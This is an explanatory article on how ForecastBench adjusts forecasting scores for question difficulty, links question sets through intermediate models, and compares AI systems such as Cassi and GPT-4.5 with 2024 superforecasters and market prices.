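Questions generated from data series have no market price to subtract. For these, analysts can estimate difficulty from the scores themselves with a two-way fixed effects model:

Bᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the forecaster's effect, γⱼ is the question's effect and εᵢⱼ is noise. A negative αᵢ means a better forecaster, and a positive γⱼ means a harder question. Adding a constant to every αᵢ and subtracting it from every γⱼ would not change how well the model fits the data, so analysts require each set of effects to sum to zero.

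The following example uses average Brier scores on two question sets. Model A answered both sets, and the humans and model B answered one each.

| Forecaster | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.10 | – |
| Model A | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Model B | – | 0.17 |

A's score was 0.06 worse on set 2, which suggests that set 2 was harder by that amount and that the humans would have scored 0.16 on it. B scored 0.17, so B is an estimated 0.01 worse than the humans, compared with 0.07 worse on raw scores. Adding the two links gives the same answer, since A was 0.04 worse than the humans and B was 0.03 better than A.

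Kevin Murphy describes fitting the model by repeating two steps. The first estimates each question's effect from its average score after subtracting the forecasters' effects. The second estimates each forecaster's effect after subtracting the questions' effects. In this example, the first pass subtracts the average score on each set, 0.12 and 0.185, which leaves the humans at −0.020 and B at −0.015, an estimated deficit of 0.005 for B. This first pass is the simple peer correction, and it understates B's deficit because the forecasters on set 2 were weaker overall than those on set 1. The estimate rises to 0.0075 on the second pass and 0.00875 on the third, and approaches 0.01 with further passes.

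The errors of the two links add up. Suppose each link uses 100 questions, and the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. Each link then has a standard error of 0.015. The links use different questions, so their errors are independent and the combined standard error is √(0.015² + 0.015²), or 0.021. The 95% interval runs from B being about 0.03 better than the humans to about 0.05 worse. With four such links, the standard error would be 0.03.

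### What breaks the link

Without model A, the scores contain no information about which set was harder. B's score of 0.17 could come from a poor forecaster on easy questions or a good one on hard questions. Software that fits a mixed-effects version of the statistical model can still produce an estimate, because that version treats question effects as random draws from a single distribution. When no forecaster links the sets, this amounts to assuming they are equally hard on average. In the example, the estimate would be that B is 0.07 worse than the humans, which is the raw difference in scores.

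The comparisons in ForecastBench are linked, but often indirectly. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, and they call the comparison "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, raised this as an objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026, and added in July that the extrapolation becomes less reliable every month.

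The objection is strongest for dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from data series and adjusts with the two-way model. For market questions, its main leaderboard subtracts the market's Brier score, so the comparison doesn't need a chain of models, but it does depend on whether market prices were about as accurate on the later questions as on the 2024 ones.

A linking model may also forecast worse in 2026 than it did in 2024, because it learns little about the world after its training data ends. If outdated knowledge worsened A's score on set 2 by 0.02, A would have scored 0.18 with current knowledge. Set 2 would then be only 0.04 harder than set 1, the humans would have scored 0.14 on it, and B's true deficit would be 0.03 instead of 0.01. The two-way model cannot detect this, because an outdated linking model and a harder question set produce the same scores.

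*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. This limits how outdated the models' knowledge can be, but it also means that more groups of models are needed to link question sets from distant dates. Linking the July 2024 questions to a set from autumn 2026 takes at least three successive groups.

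The third weakness is the assumption that the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question. Suppose A trails the humans by 0.02 on finance questions and by 0.10 on politics questions, and set 1 is three-quarters finance and one-quarter politics, which gives the observed gap of 0.04. The four scores in the table are then consistent with either of two cases for set 2. If set 2 is half finance and half politics, A's gap there is 0.06, so the humans would have scored 0.14 and B is 0.03 worse than they are. If set 2 is all finance, A's gap is 0.02, so the humans would have scored 0.18 and B is 0.01 better.

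Kevin Murphy's results show how much the choice of link can matter. The table gives Brier Indexes (higher is better) on ForecastBench sets from 26 October and 9 November 2025. xAI's Grok 4.20 entered only the first set, and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B entered only the second.

| Forecaster | October set | November set | Grok's estimated lead over Foresight through this link |
|---|---|---|---|
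| Kevin Murphy's agent | 71.9 | 74.9 | 4.2 |
| Cassi, a commercial system | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Market prices and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | – | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 69.3 | – |

The three links give conflicting estimates of which set was harder. A two-way model fitted to these figures would average the three estimates and put Grok 2.7 points ahead, compared with a raw difference of 1.2. Some of the conflict is due to chance, since each set had only 200 questions, but an analyst who used Cassi as the only link would have judged the two systems nearly equal.

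Gaps between forecasters vary with question difficulty as well as topic. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by about 0.07. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, questions about destroyed cities, lost cities and changes of government made up 9% of the mid-range set but accounted for 14% of the models' total error, even though the score already excluded each event's inherent uncertainty.

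### Methods from the tournament literature

Atanasov and Himmelstein's *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes difficulty corrections that range from standardized scores to item response models. Item response models come from educational testing, where students take overlapping sets of items and researchers jointly estimate each student's ability and each item's difficulty. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) used such methods on two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to identify skilled forecasters.

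Unlike the two-way model, an item response model can let the gap between forecasters change from question to question. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* does this for numeric questions, such as the annual change in US food prices in May 2024. People state several quantiles of their forecast, and the model describes how far each one falls from the true value. The typical size of person *j*'s error on question *i* is

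σᵢ ÷ exp(aᵢθⱼ).

Here σᵢ is the question's difficulty, θⱼ is the person's ability and aᵢ is the question's discrimination, meaning how much ability helps on it. A separate term represents error that everyone shares, such as error caused by a price shock that nobody foresaw.

On a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 0.5, a forecaster with an ability of 0 has a typical error of 1, and a forecaster with an ability of 1 has a typical error of 0.61. Doubling the difficulty doubles both errors, to 2 and 1.21, and so doubles the gap between them. If the discrimination is zero, both forecasters have the same typical error.

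An item response model fits the example of a gap that grows with difficulty better than the two-way model does, but it needs enough answers per question to estimate the extra quantities. It also needs some forecasters who answered questions from more than one set. The model gives each forecaster a single ability, so it cannot represent someone who is good at finance and bad at politics unless analysts add a separate ability for each topic.

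Some benchmarks weight each question by its discrimination. According to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Prophet Arena uses an item response model to give less weight to questions that the market had already largely settled.

In the ACE tournament, some questions stayed open for a few days and others for months, so counting every daily forecast equally lets the long questions dominate the score. Merkle and Hartman therefore extended the Brier decomposition, which splits the score into uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination, to allow weights and questions with different numbers of answer options.

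For Yes/No questions, analysts group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let Wₖ be the share of the total weight in group *k*, fₖ the stated probability, oₖ the weighted share of Yes outcomes in the group, and *y* the weighted share overall. The weighted Brier score is then

*y*(1 − *y*) + Σ Wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ Wₖ(oₖ − *y*)².

Suppose a forecaster says 10% every day for 90 days on a question that resolves No, and 60% every day for 10 days on one that resolves Yes. Weighting by day gives a Brier score of 0.025 and an uncertainty term of 0.09. Weighting by question gives 0.085 and 0.25. Both calculations use the same forecasts, but only the second gives the two questions equal weight.

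This decomposition corrects weakly for difficulty because its uncertainty term uses only the share of Yes outcomes, which can be the same in an easy set of questions and a hard one.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's simulation

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, checked its difficulty adjustment with a simulation. The true ranking of simulated forecasters is known, so researchers can measure how well each scoring method recovers it from incomplete data. FRI's technical report on ForecastBench's updated ranking method presents the results, and Dominus lists the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the true one. The last column converts each correlation into the typical (root-mean-square) error in a forecaster's rank among 100 forecasters.

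| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the truth | Typical error in places, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 | 19 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 24 |

The adjustment halves the typical error compared with raw scores. The peer score does less well, as the linking example would suggest, because it does not account for how strong the other forecasters were on each question.

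FRI also varied the kind of question it sampled. In one scenario, question difficulty for the market and for the forecasters diverged by more than the median amount, and in another by less. This matters because subtracting the market's Brier score works well only if the same questions tend to be hard for both.

The rank correlation can be high even when there is a large error in the comparison between humans and AI. If a method ranks 99 models in the right order but puts the superforecasters 20th instead of first, the rank correlation is still 0.998. Staleness could cause this kind of error, because it shifts all the newer models relative to the humans but barely changes the order of those models. The simulation therefore supports using the adjustment to rank many models, but gives much less support for using it to measure how far they are from one group of people who forecast in 2024.

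### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted its adjusted scores to the Brier Index, (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100. A forecaster who gave every actual outcome a probability of 70.6% would score 70.6, so the index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right.

The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score only if the Brier scores are averaged before they are converted to the index. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.20 on dataset questions, and another has 0.09 and 0.14. The second has the better average Brier score, 0.115 against 0.12. But if each score is converted before averaging, the first has the better average index, 67.6 against 66.3.

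ForecastBench's published figures are consistent with averaging the Brier scores first and then converting the average to an index. Kevin Murphy instead averages the two indexes, which gives his own agent 73.3 overall. ForecastBench's order of calculation would give it 71.2.

On 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. With ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, the forecast with the highest expected index is only about 72%.

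On ForecastBench, the index can also change even if no forecasts do. The adjusted score adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, and that average changes as more questions resolve. Dominus calculates that the average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. Over that period, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their Brier score stayed 0.0173 better than the market's. Indexes from different dates are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

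The choice of scale also affects projections. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time and extended it to the superforecasters' level. The line reached that level in March 2027 with Brier scores (95% interval February 2026 to January 2028) and in May 2027 with the Brier Index (April 2026 to May 2028).

Both projections used the same data, but a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Improving a Brier score from 0.12 to 0.11 adds 1.5 points to the index, while going from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. If Brier scores fall at a steady rate, the index therefore rises faster over time, and a straight line through its earlier values predicts parity too late. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on one scale than the other. FRI reported likely parity in July 2026, well before both projected dates but inside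 both intervals.

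## Benchmarks that link different question sets

ForecastBench's leaderboard still compares AI systems with forecasts the superforecasters made in July 2024. In July 2026, FRI concluded from the leaderboard that the best systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. Good Judgment disputes that conclusion, and some of its objections would remain even if the adjustment for question difficulty were perfect.

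### The July 2024 round

Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions for the round, about half market questions and half dataset questions. One templated dataset question was whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10% by a given date. They had the questions ready ten days before the forecasts were due, which left time to survey the 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public. The 17 language models had only the last 24 hours, so that the humans and models had the same news available when they finished.

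Each dataset question asked for a probability at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The published results cover the four dates up to 180 days, so 200 questions produced 422 dataset scores and 76 market scores. The 422 scores carry less information than 422 separate questions would, because forecasts about the same data series tend to be right or wrong together.

The table gives mean Brier scores (lower is better).

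| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over both the public and Claude was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). Claude scored better than the superforecasters on 31% of the questions. This version of Claude had the market prices in its prompt, and the human forecasters saw them too. Adding recent news articles to Claude's prompt made its score slightly worse, at 0.127. Without market prices, the best model scored 0.136.

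The public and Claude tied only because the two question types had equal weight. Claude did better on dataset questions and the public on market questions. If every score had counted equally, dataset questions would have made up 85% of the total, and Claude would have beaten the public with a score of 0.133 against 0.143. The superforecasters led on both types, so they would have come first under any weighting.

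Many of the market questions were still open when the paper came out, so Karger and colleagues scored those by the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd says 40% and a forecaster says 45%, the score is 0.0025. Once the question resolves, the same forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.24, even if 40% was the correct probability. Scoring open questions this way gives low scores to anybody who agrees with the crowd. Judging by the figures in Dominus, the current leaderboard counts only resolved market questions. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, with an average Brier score of 0.083, compared with the original 0.074.

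### New questions, old human forecasts

FRI releases a new question set every two weeks. Recent sets contain 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Early sets also included combination questions, which the human forecasters were not asked.

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues switched from plain Brier scores to difficulty-adjusted ones and split the leaderboard in two. The baseline board tests models without tools or market prices. The tournament board, which FRI uses for its claims about parity, allows any method, including web searches and combinations of models.

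The two question types have equal weight, although there are far more dataset scores. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions for the superforecasters. The dataset total is larger than the whole human question set because it includes each question once per forecast date. One market question therefore affects the superforecasters' overall score about nine times as much as one dataset forecast.

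A system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. A missing answer to a dataset question counts as a forecast of 50%. If a system averages 0.12 on the dataset questions it answers and misses 5% of them, its score rises to 0.1265. This penalty of 0.0065 is more than a third of the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems in March 2026.

New systems join the tournament board only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. Even then, according to FRI's analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

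Until then, a system can appear on a preliminary board, which uses only dataset questions. To appear there, the system needs 225 resolved questions, which usually takes about ten days. Only the one-week forecasts have come due by then, so an early ranking on this board measures how well a system predicts data series a week ahead.

Rankings on the preliminary board can change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment pointed out that by mid-April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck. The 17 are not all independent, though, since one company, Torchcast, had the top three.

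### From a clear lead to likely parity

The table shows how the overall comparison changed. The superforecasters' forecasts are the same in every row.

| Date of result | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Brier score, same questions |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | Adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and Grok 4.20) | Adjusted Brier score |
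| July 2026 | Likely parity | Likely parity (Cassi) | p = 0.41 for the difference |

On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the March scores were 70.6 for the superforecasters and 67.9 for the two best systems.

Bastani and colleagues offered several ways of judging the October gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. GPT-4.5's Brier score was 25% worse. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast gets, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The gap was also smaller than the 0.03 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. However, GPT-4.5 mostly copied the prices in its prompt on market questions, so its score is weak evidence of how well it could forecast by itself.

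The median forecast of the public had ranked second in 2024, and by October 2025 it was 22nd.

Projections of when AI would reach the superforecasters' level varied with the date of the projection and the type of question. The October trend line reached that level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Five months later, Kučinskas and colleagues estimated March 2027 on the same scale. The October projections by question type were June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions, both earlier than the overall date. This can happen because different models led on the two types, and matching superforecasters overall requires a single model that is good at both.

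In a survey FRI published in February 2026, people predicted even later dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI".

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and give a final probability. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above them on market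 questions.

By FRI's estimate, if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time, which means the gap was only about a quarter of its standard error. The figures were 16% and 15% for xAI's two submissions and 14% for Google DeepMind's, so those gaps were about one standard error. FRI described all of these systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the evidence for parity is clearly better for Cassi than for the others.

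A difference that is not statistically significant can still be large enough to matter. Dominus reports that the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's was 0.0220 better, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the intervals imply that Cassi's lead of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% interval for the true difference therefore runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.020 to a Cassi lead of about 0.029.

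Market questions make up half of the overall score, so this uncertainty alone adds about ±0.012 to the overall comparison. The July result therefore cannot rule out a superforecaster lead of 0.01, which is more than half the March gap. FRI fairly describes the results as fitting parity better than an AI lead.

The time horizons don't match either. The entry that Dominus tested is called Cassi-2026-05-10, and an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, exactly 50 days after 10 May. Cassi's system seems to have taken the lead on the day it became eligible. If so, every market question in its score that day had resolved within seven weeks of the forecast, whereas the superforecasters' questions had had almost two years to resolve. On dataset questions, the system had results only for forecasts a week and a month ahead, while the superforecasters' results included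 forecasts up to a year ahead.

The adjustment corrects for long-range questions being harder, but not for any change in the gap between people and AI depending on how far ahead the questions look. If the superforecasters' advantage is greater a year ahead than a week ahead, a system with only short-range results will seem closer to them than it is.

### Why the superforecasters' published score fell

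The fall in the superforecasters' index on market questions between April and August 2026, from 80.3 to 75.6, came from the constant *C* in the formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*D* + *C*)).

Here *D* is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. For the superforecasters, *D* is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. *C* is the market's average Brier score on all resolved market questions, including the thousands the superforecasters never saw.

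| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *D* for the superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| *C* | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| *D* + *C* | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Market prices were less accurate on the larger pool of resolved questions, so *C* rose and everyone's index fell. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, even though *D* was unchanged, because the square root compresses differences between larger Brier scores.

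On any given date, the formula adds the same *C* to every forecaster's score, so changes in *C* over time cannot affect their order and did not put Cassi ahead. In August, Cassi's *D* of −0.0220 gave it an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters' index.

But the constant does affect the size of a lead expressed as a percentage. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Good Judgment converted these to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error rate was about 50% larger. With the August value of *C* and the same forecasts, the Brier scores would have been 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI system's score would have been only 33% larger. The difference between the Brier scores is 0.020 with either month's constant, so it is the better figure to quote. By the April figures, the nearest AI system was also slightly less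 accurate than the market price.

The overall scores have the same problem. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score went from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026, again without any new forecasts. The gap between AI and the superforecasters narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017 over that period, but comparing GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October directly with the best systems' 0.103 in March would suggest that AI had got worse.

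### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts stay fixed. In its July reply, it called the human forecasts "a snapshot, not a live competitor". FRI also lists their age among its caveats.

The adjustment answers part of this objection because it allows for questions being harder or easier in 2026 than in 2024. On market questions, though, it depends on the markets' accuracy staying the same. If markets have become less accurate since 2024, they are easier to beat than they were for the superforecasters, and AI systems get too much credit. AI systems get too little if markets have improved. An unnoticed change of 0.005 in the markets' average error would be enough to create or erase Cassi's whole lead.

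The adjusted score estimates how the 2024 superforecasters, working as they did then, would have scored on newer questions. No adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today. They may have improved since 2024, especially because they can now use much better AI tools, a possibility that Bastani and colleagues raised in October 2025.

Wilson reported a near-tie in Metaculus' summer 2026 contest, for which the Pros made new forecasts. The contest involved different people from ForecastBench and mostly short-range questions, but its result makes it unlikely that ForecastBench shows near-parity only because its human forecasts are old.

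### Question mix and familiar templates

According to FRI, AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up data and working out how often something has happened before. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment agrees about dataset questions but thinks many market questions are similar. It cites two of FRI's examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can rely heavily on a sports database for the first and climate records for the second.

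Good Judgment gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of Cassi's market score comes from questions like these. The adjustment doesn't correct for this, because it measures how hard a question was for the market, not what kind of skill it required. An AI system that is excellent at forecasting climate records and poor at forecasting coups can have the same adjusted score as superforecasters with the opposite strengths. Equal average scores therefore don't show that the system matches superforecasters on the novel geopolitical questions that Good Judgment says its clients bring.

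Dominus also checked how uncertain the market was about each question. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters generally did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Their performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' overall lead over the market. A set with many prices near 50% could therefore make whoever answered it look better.

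For the strongest 90 entries, the difference was only 0.013. When Dominus used those entries to correct for the superforecasters' mix of prices, their lead over the market grew from 0.0173 to 0.0179, a change too small to affect the comparison with Cassi. This is good evidence that the mix of certain and uncertain questions did not produce the near-tie, but the correction does not account for the mix of topics.

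A separate concern is that the superforecasters had not seen the dataset templates before July 2024, whereas AI developers have been able to study them ever since. In one template, the question is whether a country will have more riots over a 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous year. A few very violent months can raise that average, so well over half of 30-day periods may fall below it. A developer can calculate from past data how often this happens in each country and build the answer into a system. A superforecaster with 20 questions to answer in a few days would be less likely to make that calculation.

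Such a system is better at predicting riot counts, so the adjustment rightly gives it a better score. But what it learned from the template may not help it on a question about a ceasefire. In its July post, the Forecasting Research Institute announced new dataset questions for fall 2026, which would reduce this advantage for a while. Until then, the market questions are the stronger evidence, because their wording comes from outside platforms and developers cannot study it years in advance.

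### Working alone or in teams

The superforecasters had a group stage, which Good Judgment overlooked when it wrote in April that they did not work in teams. Many of them seem to have used this stage to answer extra questions. If 39 people had each answered only their 20 assigned questions, there would have been about four forecasts per question. The average was eight, so roughly half of the forecasts were on questions that people chose themselves after the group stage began.

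Even so, the ForecastBench group used a much lighter process than the one Good Judgment sells. Good Judgment says a basic order includes at least 16 superforecasters per question, people assigned to challenge the group's reasoning, and updates as news arrives. It also cites experiments from the original tournaments in which teams beat individuals. A full team would probably have scored better than the ForecastBench group, but the adjustment can't be used to estimate how much better, because no such team has taken part.

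The complaint about updating is weaker, because AI systems also submit one forecast per question in each round and cannot revise it when news comes out later. ForecastBench measures the accuracy of a single early forecast. Good Judgment is right that the leaderboard doesn't measure how well forecasters keep a probability current for months, which a client may want.

### Many AI entries and one human group

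AI developers can enter as many systems as they like every two weeks, while the superforecasters took part once. One superforecaster in FRI's survey said that, with enough attempts, some system would beat the benchmark by chance. Dominus found 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test.

Suppose ten equally good systems each have a standard error of 0.009 on market questions, about the same as Cassi's. If their errors were independent, the top scorer would look 0.014 better than it really was, on average, which is three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. The true effect is smaller because systems that answer the same questions tend to have errors in the same direction.

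Dominus argues that Cassi needs no correction for the number of entries because FRI had named it three weeks before he began his analysis. But FRI named Cassi because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and the later test reuses many of the same results. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the only expert group and were not picked for doing well on these questions. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

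The difficulty adjustment doesn't address this problem because it treats each entry as if it were the only one. The 50-day wait helps a little by giving lucky streaks time to end. FRI notes that the results partly reflect chance and may shift as more questions resolve. Luck could easily explain Cassi's slight lead over the superforecasters on market questions, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why systems from several organizations all come close to them.

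### The round announced for fall 2026

FRI said in July that it would run a new superforecaster round in fall 2026 and add quantile questions, which ask for points on a probability distribution, such as the 95th percentile of a share's price change over a week. As of early December, it has published no results from either. When Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI equals or beats top human performance on ForecastBench, he still cited the July post as evidence. The most recent detailed standings are from August, with Cassi at 76.6 and the superforecasters at 75.6 on market questions.

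A new round would allow a direct comparison between superforecasters and current AI systems, without using a chain of older models to link them. FRI could also test the adjustment by comparing the score it predicts for superforecasters on the new questions with their actual score. Good Judgment expects little from a new round and says that repeating the 2024 format would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates, several question formats, and topics chosen by decision-makers.

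A round of the same size would also be unable to detect small gaps reliably. The superforecasters' interval on market questions implies that their score relative to the market varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the difference between superforecasters and an AI system varies by the same amount, 100 shared market questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.018. Detecting a gap the size of Cassi's current lead, 0.0047, would require about 1,500 questions.

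Full results will also take time. Two years after the first round, about a third of its market questions had not resolved. The first results from a round held this fall will mostly come from questions about data series a week or a month ahead, the type of question AI systems already handle best.

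## Comparisons with market prices and crowd forecasts

Researchers can score a language model against a market price, but a model with access to the price can repeat it and score exactly as well as the market without any forecasting skill. To improve on the price, the model needs information or judgment that the price does not already reflect.

ForecastBench takes its market questions from four sites, of which only Polymarket uses real money. Manifold's traders use play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect probabilities from volunteers. FRI records each question's market price or crowd forecast when it builds the question set, and forecasters on the tournament board receive this "freeze value" with the question.

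### Copying the price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices given in its prompt (the "freeze values"). Its forecasts matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point.

A high correlation alone does not prove copying, since any two sensible forecasters will give about 1% to an almost impossible event. The exact matches and the tiny median distance are harder to explain without copying.

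A forecaster can add information even if its forecasts correlate highly with market prices. Suppose a system copies the market price on 95 out of 100 questions. On the other five, the price is 20%, the true chance is 60%, and the system forecasts 60%. Its forecasts still track the price closely, but its expected Brier score over all 100 questions is 0.008 better than the market's. That is more than Cassi's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters in August 2026.

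Many other entries stay close to the price. Dominus, a pseudonymous author who has published the analysis code, found that 77 of 531 forecast sets had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, and nine were above 0.99. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Its developers have not published their prompts, so it is unclear whether the system copied the freeze value, looked up a newer price or reached similar numbers independently.

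FRI's own baseline models provide a cleaner test, because FRI runs them twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. Including the price in the prompt improved the Brier Index in 29 of the runs, and the median improvement was 15.66 points. The table gives figures from August 2026 for comparison (higher is better).

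| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The freeze value, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price improved their forecasts, but they would have done better still by submitting the price itself. These models cannot search for news, so the price may be their only up-to-date information about an event. Part of the 16-point gain therefore comes from learning what has happened since their training data ended.

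Prices in the prompt can also hide progress, because a model that copies the price cannot improve its score much by becoming a better forecaster. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the leaderboard where models see prices and by 0.036 on the one where they do not.

The superforecasters also saw freeze values on all 90 market questions in their set. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So a difference in access to market prices does not explain their lead over the baseline models.

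### The score for submitting the price unchanged

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by always copying the freeze value, which is the market price FRI records ten days before forecasts are due. The calculation has to allow for that gap because FRI measures a question's difficulty by the market price on the due date, which reflects more news and is more accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions where both prices are known, the freeze value had an average Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767.

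Someone who copies the freeze value therefore does 0.0076 worse than the price that FRI uses for scoring. On 11 August 2026, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions was 0.0769. Adding the two and converting to the Brier Index gives

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9,

or 70.93 with unrounded figures. Any score above this is evidence that a forecaster added something to the number in the prompt, though the addition might only be a newer price. A system with web access could look up the price on the due date and submit that, which would earn 72.26. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4.5 would have done better this way than by copying the older number.

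Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (about three-quarters) scored 70.93 or less and would have done at least as well by copying the market's forecasts. Dominus recommends that FRI mark this threshold on the leaderboard. The threshold would change with the market's average Brier score.

Dominus also tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions differed significantly from the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Before correction, two were significantly ahead, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that about 90 entries were close enough to the market to beat it by luck, and that luck alone would put about two of them significantly ahead.

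The test compares entries with the due-date price, although Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price in their prompts (the freeze value). An entry that copied the freeze value would fall 0.0076 behind the due-date price on average and, over thousands of questions, could count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may therefore be no worse than the freeze value. The results so far cannot separate a small real lead from the luckiest of many attempts, so the lack of a demonstrable winner does not mean that nobody can beat the price.

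### Why uncertain markets are easier to beat

If the price is *m*, the forecast is *f* and the true probability is *p*, the forecaster's expected lead over the market in Brier points is

(*m* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)².

Even a perfect forecaster can improve on the market's expected Brier score by only (*m* − *p*)², where *m* is the market price and *p* is the true chance of the event. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 65%, the improvement is 0.0225. If the price is 3% and the true chance is 1%, it is only 0.0004, even though the price is three times the true chance.

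Losing to a near-certain price is much easier. A forecaster who cautiously says 10% when the price and the true chance are both 3% loses 0.0049, as much as a perfect forecaster would gain on twelve questions like the previous one.

Language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes models giving 60% to events with a true chance of about 85%, or 95% to events that are already certain. The system corrects this with Platt scaling, which moves probabilities away from 50% along a fitted curve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models were less confident than the market even when the prompt included the market price.

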